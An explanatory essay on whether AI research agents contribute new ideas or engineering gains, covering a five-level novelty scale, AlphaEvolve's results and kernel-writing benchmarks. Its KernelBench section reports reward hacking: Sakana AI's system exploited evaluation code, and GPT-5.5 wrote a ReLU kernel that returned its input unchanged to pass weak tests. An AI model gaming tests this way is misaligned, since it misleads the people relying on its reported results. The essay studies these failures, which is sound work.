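# Do AI research agents produce new ideas or only engineering gains?

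## What counts as a new idea in AI research

AI research agents are language models that run in a loop with software tools and do research with little human help. They propose a change, run an experiment, read the result and decide what to try next. Laboratories and universities increasingly use these agents for AI research, where they have written faster code for AI chips, adjusted training runs, proposed neural network designs and drafted whole papers. Some observers see this as the start of machines that invent better machines, while others see fast, inexpensive engineering on existing ideas.

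The difference between new ideas and engineering gains matters for forecasting AI. Today's frontier models all come from broadly the same recipe, the language-model paradigm. A large neural network learns from text, then from reinforcement learning, and improves as developers devote more computing power to it. Agents that only refine this recipe speed up progress within it, and how long the speed-up lasts depends on how many refinements remain to be found.

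Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, put this into a small model. They work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, agents only a share $\lambda$ near the bottom. If people and agents spend $x_H$ and $x_A$ on searching, and find apples at rates $r_H$ and $r_A$, then

$$\text{apples remaining} = \lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

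Spending more on agents shrinks only the first term. Once that term is close to zero, progress falls back to the human pace, so each new generation of models brings a jump and then a plateau. Most earlier economic models of AI-assisted research imply a lasting acceleration instead. Cunningham and Shetty also show how progress could keep accelerating, since better agents can make advances that weaker ones can't. This would happen if each doubling of agents' ability led to more than a doubling in the next generation. They offer that part as a proof of concept.

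Small refinements can still add up to large gains. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year over the past decade, and attribute this largely to an accumulation of many small changes, with few breakthroughs. Combined with better hardware (1.5 times a year) and higher spending (2.5 times), this means effective computing power grows roughly tenfold a year. They also treat paradigm shifts and recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI, with each system better at making the next) as separate routes to more capable systems, which could run in parallel. So an agent that never had a new idea might still contribute a great deal to AI progress, as long as there are enough small improvements left to find.

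### How a frontier model comes about

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. Its architecture specifies the layers, how they connect, and what each one computes. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a small but unusually open model. The model has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion of them on any one token (a word or a piece of a word), because its mixture-of-experts architecture routes each token through only some parts of the network.

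The training regime is the procedure by which the network learns. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token in a text, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and an update rule called the optimiser adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. Instella-MoE's developers pretrained it on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. They then continued training on a mixture richer in science and reasoning, extended the length of text the model can handle, and fine-tuned it on example answers and on pairs of answers where one was better than the other. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores.

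Most of the arithmetic involved is multiplying large matrices. This is done by kernels, which are small, heavily used programs that each perform one mathematical operation on a chip. A faster kernel makes the same model cheaper to produce.

These parts differ in how quickly a researcher learns whether a change has worked. Timing a kernel takes moments. A change to the optimiser or the architecture may look good in a small network but fail in a large one, and the large run is expensive. For this reason, Cunningham and Shetty's sketch, which they describe as very heuristic, treats pretraining as hard for agents, and prompts and the software around a model as easy.

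### How a research agent works

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a minimal version of the loop in 2026. In his open-source project, *karpathy/autoresearch*, an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the edit if the result improved and discards it otherwise, then starts again. Cunningham and Shetty report that the agent tried around 700 changes over about two days and found about 20 whose gains added up.

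The scaffold and the evaluator, both outside the language model, shape what such an agent can find. The scaffold is the code, prompts and tools that turn the model into an agent. It determines what the agent can edit, what it keeps in memory and how it picks its next attempt. Some scaffolds keep a population of candidate programs and derive new ones from the best, as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does. The evaluator is the automatic test that scores each candidate. In autoresearch, the only score is the trained model's loss on text held back from training.

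Nothing in the basic loop checks whether a change is new. An edit the agent remembers from a published paper gets the same five minutes of training as an edit without precedent, and the one with the better score is kept. Judging novelty requires examining the surviving edits afterwards.

### Five levels of novelty

A scale helps with that inspection. Human examples for its first four levels come from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition started by the engineer Keller Jordan. Entrants train a small language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019 to a target loss as fast as they can. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records.

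| Level | What it consists of | Human example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuning | Choosing numbers or known options within a fixed design | Lowering a cap on the model's raw output scores from 30 to 15 |
| Engineering optimisation | Making the same computation faster or cheaper | Moving to a newer release of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training (8% faster) |
| Recombination | Joining known techniques in a way not tried before | Giving a language model the skip connections of a 2015 image network (8% faster) |
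| New method | A mechanism or procedure whose core idea is absent from earlier work on the problem | The Muon optimiser (21% faster) |
| New paradigm | Replacing the recipe itself | The transformer, which displaced recurrent networks in language modelling |

Skip connections pass the output of early layers directly to later ones. The pattern was familiar in computer vision, and the speedrun entry used it in a different setting, where it helped.

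Standard optimisers such as AdamW set the step size for each parameter separately. Muon, from October 2024, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and evens out the whole update so that a few strong directions don't dominate. It does this with a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration. In the simplest form, each pass turns every singular value $s$ of the update matrix (its strength along one direction) into $(3s - s^3)/2$, which pushes values between 0 and 1 closer to 1. The passes consist of matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very fast. With Muon, training time in the speedrun fell from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

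The levels rank novelty, regardless of the size of the gain. One speedrun record combined two published techniques, an activation function and a way of normalising attention, and made training 32% faster, a larger gain than Muon's.

Other researchers use similar categories. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a test of how well models choose experiments, sort submissions into tuned, composed, modified and invented. "Composed" corresponds to recombination, and "invented", which requires a structural component that does not exist in the literature, corresponds to a new method. "Modified", which covers a known component with a structural change, falls between the two. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) keeps the label "novel approach" after manual review only where the core idea clearly goes beyond established approaches for the task, which is close to the fourth level here.

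### The transformer, and why the borders blur

Before 2017 the leading language systems were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence in order and keeps a running state: the state at word 50 depends on the state at word 49, so the computer cannot start on one before it has finished the other. That wastes chips built to do thousands of things at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and relied on attention, a mechanism that lets every position in a text draw directly on every other. For each token the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. With these stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$,

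$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ measures how well each query matches each key. The softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the output for each token is the weighted average of the values. A self-attention layer processes all positions in parallel, so it needs a constant number of sequential steps, while a recurrent layer needs on the order of $n$ for a text of $n$ tokens.

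The transformer's gains were clear immediately. On a standard English–German translation test, the large version scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier result was 26.36, from a combination of several models. The small version scored 27.3 and took about 1/23 as much computation to train as that combination.

Most of the transformer's parts were old, though. According to *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), a history of the technique, researchers had been modifying attention and applying it to different tasks since 2015. They had already used self-attention, which relates the words in a text to one another, for reading comprehension and summarisation. The transformer's residual connections (shortcuts around each layer) and layer normalisation (rescaling a layer's outputs) came from earlier papers, which Vaswani and colleagues cite.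 Two rival designs, ByteNet and ConvS2S, had already dropped recurrence and used convolutions instead.

"Attention Is All You Need" notes that its attention formula was already known except for the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If the entries of two vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so long vectors tend to produce large dot products. The authors suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where learning nearly stops. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the variance back to 1. The paper also introduced multi-head attention, which runs several attention operations side by side, and a new way to mark word order.

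In June 2017, a strict reviewer could have called the Transformer a recombination of known parts with a few modifications. A generous one would have called it a new method, because nobody had built such a system on self-attention alone. Neither could have known that it would become a new paradigm, because that depended on what other researchers did next. The Muon optimizer could also be called a recombination, since the Newton–Schulz iteration it uses is far older than deep learning. Any invention can be broken into known pieces if it is divided finely enough, so the workable rule is to judge the core idea rather than the parts, and to accept that some cases will be borderline.

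### New and useful are different things

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both original and useful, and *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) applies that definition to research agents. A product can have either quality without the other.

Useful results are often not new. Cunningham and Shetty report that in one benchmark of program optimisation, an agent made a calculation on graphs 142 times faster by replacing plain Python code with calls to BLAS, a standard linear algebra library. Any experienced programmer would know the trick. A new idea can also bring no measurable gain. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, marked word order with a pattern of sine and cosine waves. The researchers also tried the existing method, in which the network learns its own markers, and got nearly identical scores. They kept the waves because they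 hoped these would carry over to texts longer than any in training, which their test did not measure.

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* also distinguishes ideas new to the agent from ideas new relative to all documented human solutions. An agent may work out for itself something that a person published in 2015, which is evidence of its ability but adds nothing to the field. The five levels above concern what is new to the field.

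### Three questions to ask of every case

Credit for an idea depends partly on who chose the problem and the space of possible changes. A footnote in the transformer paper lists who did what: Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, Noam Shazeer proposed the scaled and multi-head forms of attention, and Niki Parmar designed, tuned and evaluated many variants. Reports on agents seldom divide the work so clearly. The company Prime Intellect set agents to work on a track of the speedrun that fixes the model, the data and the architecture, and leaves open only the optimiser and related settings, so no agent there could have come up with a new architecture. Where a person has already picked a promising area and the agent searches it, part of the idea belongs to the person. When agents choose for themselves, they seem to stay close to the questions they were given.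 In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), only 10.5% of AI-generated ideas contained a research question absent from the papers the agents started from, though a language model classified the ideas.

An agent can find only what its evaluator rewards. If the score is the loss after five minutes of training, an idea that helps only after five days will lose to a better learning rate. Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, made a broader form of this argument in a talk that Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) summarises. She argued that an agent with a clean measure of success is free to find solutions that no person would try, as DeepMind's Go program did with its 37th move against Lee Sedol in 2016. Most research has no such measure, and nobody yet knows how to reward novelty or a promising dead end. A poor evaluator also encourages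 cheating, and an exploit can look like an original idea until someone reads the code.

Adoption by others at scale is the one test that the inventor does not control. Muon passes it. It was first used on a model the size of GPT-2, and the developers of Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, and GLM-4.5, with 355 billion, later trained with it. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the open frontier mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 with disclosed recipes use it as their main optimiser in place of AdamW. But adoption measures usefulness, not novelty. New versions of PyTorch are widely adopted too, so this test has to be used together with the five levels.

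Evidence from adoption is also slow to arrive and partly hidden. The big models that use Muon came many months after the speedrun record, so a result from the summer of 2026 that nobody has adopted by October may just be too recent. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* points out that most developers who release a model's parameters keep the training data and full recipe to themselves or document them only in part. A commercial model could already be using an agent's idea without outsiders being able to tell.

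## AlphaEvolve and the search for faster algorithms

AlphaEvolve is a research agent from Google DeepMind that improves computer programs by trial and error. DeepMind announced it in May 2025, so outsiders have had more than a year to check its results, build on them and in some cases beat them.

AlphaEvolve had two forerunners at DeepMind. AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, writes that DeepMind has conceded it could not extend AlphaTensor to other problems. FunSearch (2023) put a language model inside an evolutionary loop that could change only a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, present their system as a much enlarged FunSearch. It edits files of hundreds of lines, can optimize several scores at once, and needs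 thousands of model outputs instead of millions. Its results also improve with better language models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

### How the loop runs

A person first writes the evaluator, which returns one or more scores, where higher is better. If the goal is to find the largest possible graph with some property, the evaluator runs the candidate program, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size. The person also supplies a complete starting program and marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. This program can be crude, with functions that just return a constant. The person can also add background, such as equations, instructions or research papers.

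AlphaEvolve then draws a parent program from its archive, along with a few other good programs as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code to find and its replacement. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluator on the new program, and repeats the cycle.

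The archive must preserve variety as well as quality, because a search that keeps only the current leader soon gets stuck. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, only correct programs with top scores return to the archive, and selection also considers traits such as length and complexity. One technique, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into cells by such traits and keeps the best in each cell. Another, the island model, lets several populations develop separately.

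Users also choose what kind of program AlphaEvolve evolves. It can be the answer itself, a function that constructs the answer, or a program that searches for the answer within a fixed amount of computing time. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that search programs are useful because the language model, which needs a lot of computing power, designs a search strategy that needs much less and can be run many times. AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result came from a search program that Gemini wrote.

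Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a small image classifier. Gemini proposes adding layers and switching from the Adam optimiser to AdamW, because AdamW is generally the better choice. This is textbook advice, and although the example only demonstrates the format, it suggests that the proposals start from common knowledge in the field.

### What it cannot do without an evaluator

Without an evaluator, AlphaEvolve could not tell good programs from bad ones and would be only a language model making suggestions. Novikov and colleagues therefore exclude tasks that require manual experiments and limit their work to mathematics, computer science and the optimisation of computer systems. Users can ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as simplicity, but these grades only supplement the evaluator.

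The evaluator also can't use too much compute. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible. That is plenty for testing a kernel but far too little for testing a new architecture or optimiser at the scale of Gemini, which limits what AlphaEvolve can contribute to AI research.

An evaluator that takes little compute can also favor worse programs. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve. On programming-contest problems, they compared the public score, which guided the search, with a private set of tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that the public score improved while the private one got worse. On one problem, one system lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests despite a better public score,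 while another gained 1,606.

The commercial version also requires customers to choose what to measure. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced its release to customers in December 2025, and general availability followed in July 2026. Google Cloud explains that customers set a scoring function in a "measure" step, and AlphaEvolve optimises the code against it.

### Savings in Google's own computing

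Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the system, lists four improvements to Google's computing.

| Part | What changed | Reported gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borg, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | A new rule for assigning jobs | 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, recovered continuously |
| An arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, Google's AI chip | Removal of unnecessary bits | No figure |
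| A matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini | A better way of splitting a large multiplication into smaller ones | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini's training time 1% shorter |
| FlashAttention, a program that computes attention on GPUs | Rewritten low-level instructions | Up to 32.5% faster |

All four are engineering optimisation. The scheduler runs the same jobs on the same machines with less waste, the circuit has to give the same results as before, and the two kernels do the same mathematics in less time. Choosing how to split a multiplication is close to tuning. Google's engineers picked the components and defined success, and AlphaEvolve found the changes.

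The scheduling rule has the best evidence of usefulness, since it had been in production for over a year when DeepMind announced it. It is also simple enough for engineers to read and debug. For the Gemini kernel, DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve replaced weeks of expert effort with days of automated experiments, which may matter as much as the speed-up. The figures all come from Google, though. Davis finds them impressive but says he doesn't have enough information to evaluate them.

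The kernel result is worth working through, because it shows how little a faster part can do for the whole. Suppose the kernel takes up a share $f$ of Gemini's training time, and it becomes $s$ times as fast. The training time saved is

$$\text{saving} = f\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

A 23% speed-up means $s = 1.23$, so the kernel takes $1/1.23 = 81.3\%$ of its earlier time, a saving of 18.7%. This cut total training time by 1%, so the kernel's original share of that time, $f$, was about $0.01/0.187$, or 5.3%. The total saving approaches $f$ as $s$ grows, so even an infinitely fast kernel would save only about 5% of training time. A second 23% speed-up would save another 0.8%.

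The estimate is rough because DeepMind rounded its figures. If the true saving were between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share of training time would be between 2.7% and 8%. If DeepMind meant that the kernel takes 23% less time, the share would be 4.3%. In each case, further work on this kernel can save only a small part of training time, so larger gains have to come from other parts of training.

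If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 1% saving is worth a little over three days of progress. On a training run as expensive as Gemini's, that is still a lot of money. The same calculation isn't possible for the FlashAttention kernel, because DeepMind doesn't say what share of total running time it takes up. A 32.5% speed-up cuts the kernel's time by at most 24.5%. Other groups have since built agents that specialise in writing such kernels.

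### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. If you treat a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, you can apply his method twice and use $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications.

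Every method of this kind has the same form. It computes $R$ products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of entries of the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries of the second, and then adds up these products, with further weights, to get each entry of the answer:

$$m_r = \Big(\sum_{i,j} u^{(r)}_{ij} a_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i,j} v^{(r)}_{ij} b_{ij}\Big), \qquad c_{ij} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} w^{(r)}_{ij}\, m_r$$

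Finding an algorithm means finding weights $u$, $v$ and $w$ that give the right answer for all matrices, with $R$ as small as possible. A computer can search for them by starting from random weights and adjusting them step by step to reduce the error, much as in training a neural network.

DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve a minimal skeleton of such a search program. Over 15 successive edits, AlphaEvolve changed the optimiser, how the weights are initialised, the loss function and the settings to try. The finished program then found the 48-multiplication algorithm. The search covered 54 combinations of matrix sizes. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of them and improved on it for 14, leaving two where it fell short.

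How new the 48-multiplication result is depends on the kind of numbers used. AlphaTensor had already reached 47 in 2022, but only for binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's algorithm works for real and complex matrices, but some of its weights are complex, so it has to multiply complex numbers even when both matrices are real. Davis points out that one complex multiplication takes three real ones. By his count, the method needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices, so it is never better than Strassen's 49. This objection stopped applying in June 2025, when Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a transformed version of AlphaEvolve's algorithm that has only rational weights and needs 48 real multiplications.

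For ordinary numbers, 48 was also an old figure. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published an identity that trades multiplications for additions:

$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2$$

Each of the 16 entries in a 4×4 product then needs two multiplications, or 32 in all. Each correction term depends on only one row or one column, so the method can compute it once and reuse it. This adds 8 multiplications for the rows and 8 for the columns, for a total of 48. But the identity relies on $xy = yx$, which holds for numbers but not for matrices in general. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's do not rely on it, so they also work recursively, with blocks of a larger matrix as the entries. DeepMind's claim of the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years is about methods of this more useful type.

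Applied repeatedly, a method that uses 49 multiplications gives an algorithm that takes about $n^{2.807}$ steps for $n \times n$ matrices, and a method that uses 48 gives one that takes about $n^{2.792}$. A 1979 algorithm by Dario Bini and colleagues had already lowered the exponent to 2.7799. The best known exponent when AlphaEvolve came out was about 2.37, though Davis calls the algorithms behind it completely impractical. He also doubts that the small-matrix results have much practical value or theoretical interest, but says he isn't an expert.

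On the five-level scale, the result counts as recombination. Searching numerically for weights is an old idea, AlphaTensor had worked on the same problem, and the edits to the search program changed standard parts of an optimisation routine. A generous reviewer could rate the result higher because the recipe of 48 products was new and 15 edits in a row are unlikely to be luck, but nobody has reported a new principle in it that would help with other matrix sizes.

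### Open problems in mathematics

DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, some proposed by the mathematicians Terence Tao, Jordan Ellenberg and Javier Gómez-Serrano. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. One improvement concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, where the previous best was 592. Nobody knows the true maximum, which could be as high as 868.

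Davis compares this with the earlier result of 592, which followed from a mathematician's study of geometric symmetries. He suspects that such work is more likely to lead to further results than an extra sphere found by search. He also complains that DeepMind described only the problems where AlphaEvolve set a record, and left out the human time, computing power and number of attempts behind each one. These details would show how much of each result came from the people who set up the search.

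AlphaEvolve later raised the lower bounds on five Ramsey numbers by one each, for instance from 60 to 61 for $R(3,13)$, according to Znews' *Google gây sốc*, a Vietnamese news report from March 2026. The previous records were 6 to 20 years old. A Ramsey number $R(r,s)$ is the smallest size at which every network must contain either $r$ points that are all connected to each other or $s$ points with no connections between them. Building one larger network that avoids both is enough to raise a lower bound, and a program can check such a network exactly. Some of AlphaEvolve's search programs started at random and others from known algebraic constructions such as Paley graphs, so this too was a search that recombined known ideas.

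### What the edits consist of

DeepMind has published little about the thousands of unsuccessful edits, so the best evidence on what such a search does comes from Pelleriti and colleagues and their open-source systems. They used a language model to help label every edit in their runs, and checked 200 of the labels against a person's. Tuning numerical settings was the most common kind of edit by far. Calls to an outside library, changes that made the program faster, and changes to its structure were less common but the most likely to raise the score. The label for outside libraries was the least reliable of the nine.

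The searches were also wasteful. About 30% of the lines the agents added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run. The winning program was typically four to six edits away from the starting one, and most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to it.

AlphaEvolve may do better than this. The 15 edits behind the matrix result are a much longer chain, and the open-source runs had only 100 steps each. But the gap between AlphaEvolve and its imitators doesn't look large. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open-source system, beat AlphaEvolve's published record on a circle-packing problem using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and also using a small open model after some additional search. The margin was tiny, with the small model scoring 2.9396 against AlphaEvolve's 2.9379. Still, the result suggests that much of the success on problems like these comes from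 a good evaluator and many rounds of search, and that Gemini has no special role.

### The matrix multiplication exponent in 2026

In August 2026, DeepMind and three academic theorists applied AlphaEvolve to the large-scale version of the matrix problem. The exponent $\omega$ is the lowest power for which $n \times n$ matrices can be multiplied in about $n^\omega$ steps. It is at least 2, because the answer alone has $n^2$ entries. Every improvement for some 40 years before that had used the laser method, which starts from an object that takes few steps to compute and extracts many matrix multiplications from it. In its current form, the method produces a large optimisation problem, and any valid solution proves an upper bound on $\omega$. This problem is nearly ideal for AlphaEvolve because the bound itself serves as the score, and a poor but valid solution still proves a weaker bound.

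Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They are unusually clear about what the researchers did and what AlphaEvolve did. The earlier record used three levels of recursion and about 25,000 adjustable numbers. The researchers wanted four levels, which meant nearly 7 million. They rewrote the problem so that a GPU could work on many parts of it in parallel, and replaced the older solver with gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction used in machine learning. For one awkward part of the problem, they used the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, a standard tool in optimal transport. These changes lowered the bound by about 0.000097 before AlphaEvolve was used.

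AlphaEvolve then edited the optimisation program. Each candidate ran for about five hours on one GPU and returned a bound, and each new generation started from its parent's best solution. This brought the total improvement to about 0.000162, of which people contributed roughly 60% and AlphaEvolve 40%. Finally, the team proved the bound by checking the solution with exact fractions instead of rounded decimals.

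The researchers' contribution is a recombination: they applied known machine learning methods to a problem where those methods were new. AlphaEvolve's contribution is tuning, or something close to it, within a framework that other mathematicians had built. The gain has no practical use, since even for matrices with a million rows, the lower exponent alone reduces $n^\omega$ by only about 0.2%. Dupont and colleagues say their improvement is comparable to most of those since 1990. They expect further modest gains from the same approach, and think larger ones will probably require new mathematical ideas.

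Others used the same approach to beat the AlphaEvolve record in less than two months. An independent developer posted a slightly better bound in early October, using a MacBook and a proof assistant, according to the project's title. The next day Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, reported a bound of 2.37115924. He kept the framework and the four levels, but reduced the problem to 212,820 numbers by making parts of the construction share their settings. He used generative AI tools for some of the work, but not AlphaEvolve.

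The framework, like the Gemini kernel, has a limit. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, recalls a 2015 proof that a broad version of the laser method, applied to the object everyone had been using, can't bring the bound below 2.3078. By late October, preprints from OpenAI had lowered the bound to 2.25 using what Li describes as a new technique, and Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, had extended that proof to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

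## Agents that speed up kernels and training code

AlphaEvolve wrote faster kernels for Google, and speeding up kernels is the kind of work that suits research agents best. The existing program supplies the correct answers, so the evaluator only has to compare the new program's output with the old one's and time both programs, which takes seconds. An agent can try hundreds of versions in a day and get a definite result for each, which is rare in research.

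Human experts also find it hard to write fast GPU kernels. A GPU runs thousands of small threads at once, and a fast kernel keeps them busy while moving as little data as possible between the chip's fast and slow memory. An agent that can't predict which arrangement of threads and data will be fastest can time each one.

Most kernel results, including AlphaEvolve's, count as engineering optimisation because the kernel's output has to stay the same. But some ways to speed up a kernel are much cleverer than others, and it matters whether the agent or a person thought of them.

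### KernelBench, and speedups that weren't real

Most work on kernel-writing agents starts from KernelBench, a 2025 set of 250 problems. Each problem is a short PyTorch program, and the model must write a faster replacement in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. One hundred of the problems are single operations such as matrix multiplication, another hundred are chains of operations that a good programmer would fuse into one kernel, and fifty are whole networks.

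In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer wrote kernels many times faster than PyTorch's. Outside programmers soon found that some of the speedups weren't real, and Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had exploited weaknesses in the evaluation code. In a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), the company concluded that benchmarks for such kernels often lead to artificial speedups. It also had trouble speeding up backward kernels, which compute how each parameter should change during training. In *LLM4LLM* (2026), a comparison of kernel-writing systems, the AI CUDA Engineer solves 82% of KernelBench's fused-chain problems correctly, and its kernels run on average 1.36 times as fast as PyTorch's.

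The problem went beyond one company. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found two flaws in the standard way of scoring KernelBench. One is a slow baseline. Recent Nvidia chips contain Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply matrices at slightly lower precision but up to eight times as fast as the general-purpose cores. PyTorch uses them for ordinary 32-bit numbers only if the programmer turns on a setting called TF32, which takes one line of code. KernelBench left TF32 off, so a kernel that just called Nvidia's matrix library looked like a large improvement.

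The other flaw is that the tests used only random numbers between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 had to write a kernel for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Its kernel checked whether the input had the same shape as the test data and, if so, returned it unchanged. The tests contained no negative numbers, so this output was correct, and the kernel scored a 374-fold speedup.

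Zhang and colleagues turned on TF32 in the PyTorch baseline and added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models they evaluated, fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times. These are geometric means, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out. After these changes, none of the seven models beat PyTorch on average at any level of difficulty. On fused chains, the new baseline caused most of the drop, lowering GPT-5.5 from 1.67 to 0.88 by itself. On single operations, the hidden tests lowered its score from 1.37 to 1.17 before the baseline was changed.

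Even when the average speedup is below 1, the kernels can be useful, because an engineer can keep the faster ones and use PyTorch for the rest. GPT-5.5's kernels were faster than PyTorch on 52% of the single operations, 65% of the fused chains and 32% of the whole networks. About 28% of its correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch did.

The models in that study wrote five kernels per problem and could not run them. Agents that test and revise their code score much higher. *CUDA Agent* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on this kind of work. It wrote correct kernels for 98.8% of problems and beat `torch.compile`, PyTorch's automatic optimiser, on 96.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro beat `torch.compile` on 66% to 69%. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents ran up to 50 experiments per campaign. On the 54 problems that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus both solved, GPT-5.2 averaged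 5.17 times the speed of `torch.compile` and Claude Opus averaged 4.63 times.

Both results predate the stricter tests, so they may shrink under them. Ordinary averages also overstate these systems' gains, because a few very large speedups can pull the average up. *LLM4LLM* lists one system, KernelBlaster, with a mean speedup of 10.2 and a geometric mean of only 2.6.

### Whose idea is in the kernel?

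The best evidence on this comes from Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026). *D2K-Bench* pairs each of 26 tasks from training and running language models, such as attention and mixture-of-experts layers, with a kernel written by human experts. Every agent did each task twice, with a limit of 350 turns, once with only the task and once with a written explanation of the experts' design as well. The explanation covered the algorithm, data movement and low-level tricks, but the agents never saw the experts' code.

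One of the tasks is the matrix step in the Muon optimiser, and it shows what an expert idea looks like here. The kernel applies five rounds of updates to a large matrix $X$, with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns in one case:

$$R_k = X_k X_k^T, \qquad P_k = a_k I + b_k R_k + c_k R_k^2, \qquad X_{k+1} = P_k X_k$$

The simple program does two large multiplications per round, one to get $R_k$ and one to update $X$, so ten in all. The kernel instead updates the much smaller square matrix $R$ directly, as $R_{k+1} = P_k R_k P_k^T$, and collects the product of all the $P_k$ in another small matrix $Q$, which it multiplies by $X$ once at the end. The experts also restart the process after two rounds to stop rounding errors from building up. This leaves four large multiplications instead of ten, but adds more small ones.

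The table gives the speed of each model's kernels relative to the first correct kernels that Claude Fable 5 wrote without help. On the same scale, the experts' kernels score 2.33 and plain PyTorch 0.056. A failed task counts as 0.5.

| Model | On its own | With the experts' design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
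| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was well below the experts until it had their design, which brought it almost exactly to their level. So it could write the code but hadn't found the best ideas by itself. GPT-6 Astra was 15% faster than the experts without any help. It still gained from the explanations, mostly from the part about the algorithm, which suggests that it had missed a better approach on some tasks.

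I wouldn't conclude that Astra invents better kernels than people do. The experts' kernels come from public libraries such as vLLM, which have to handle many kinds of input, while the agents knew the 85 configurations they would be timed on. The libraries' designs may also be in the models' training data. Still, the agents did more than tune code, because some Muon kernels ran faster than the theoretical minimum time for the PyTorch version, which is possible only if those kernels did a smaller calculation.

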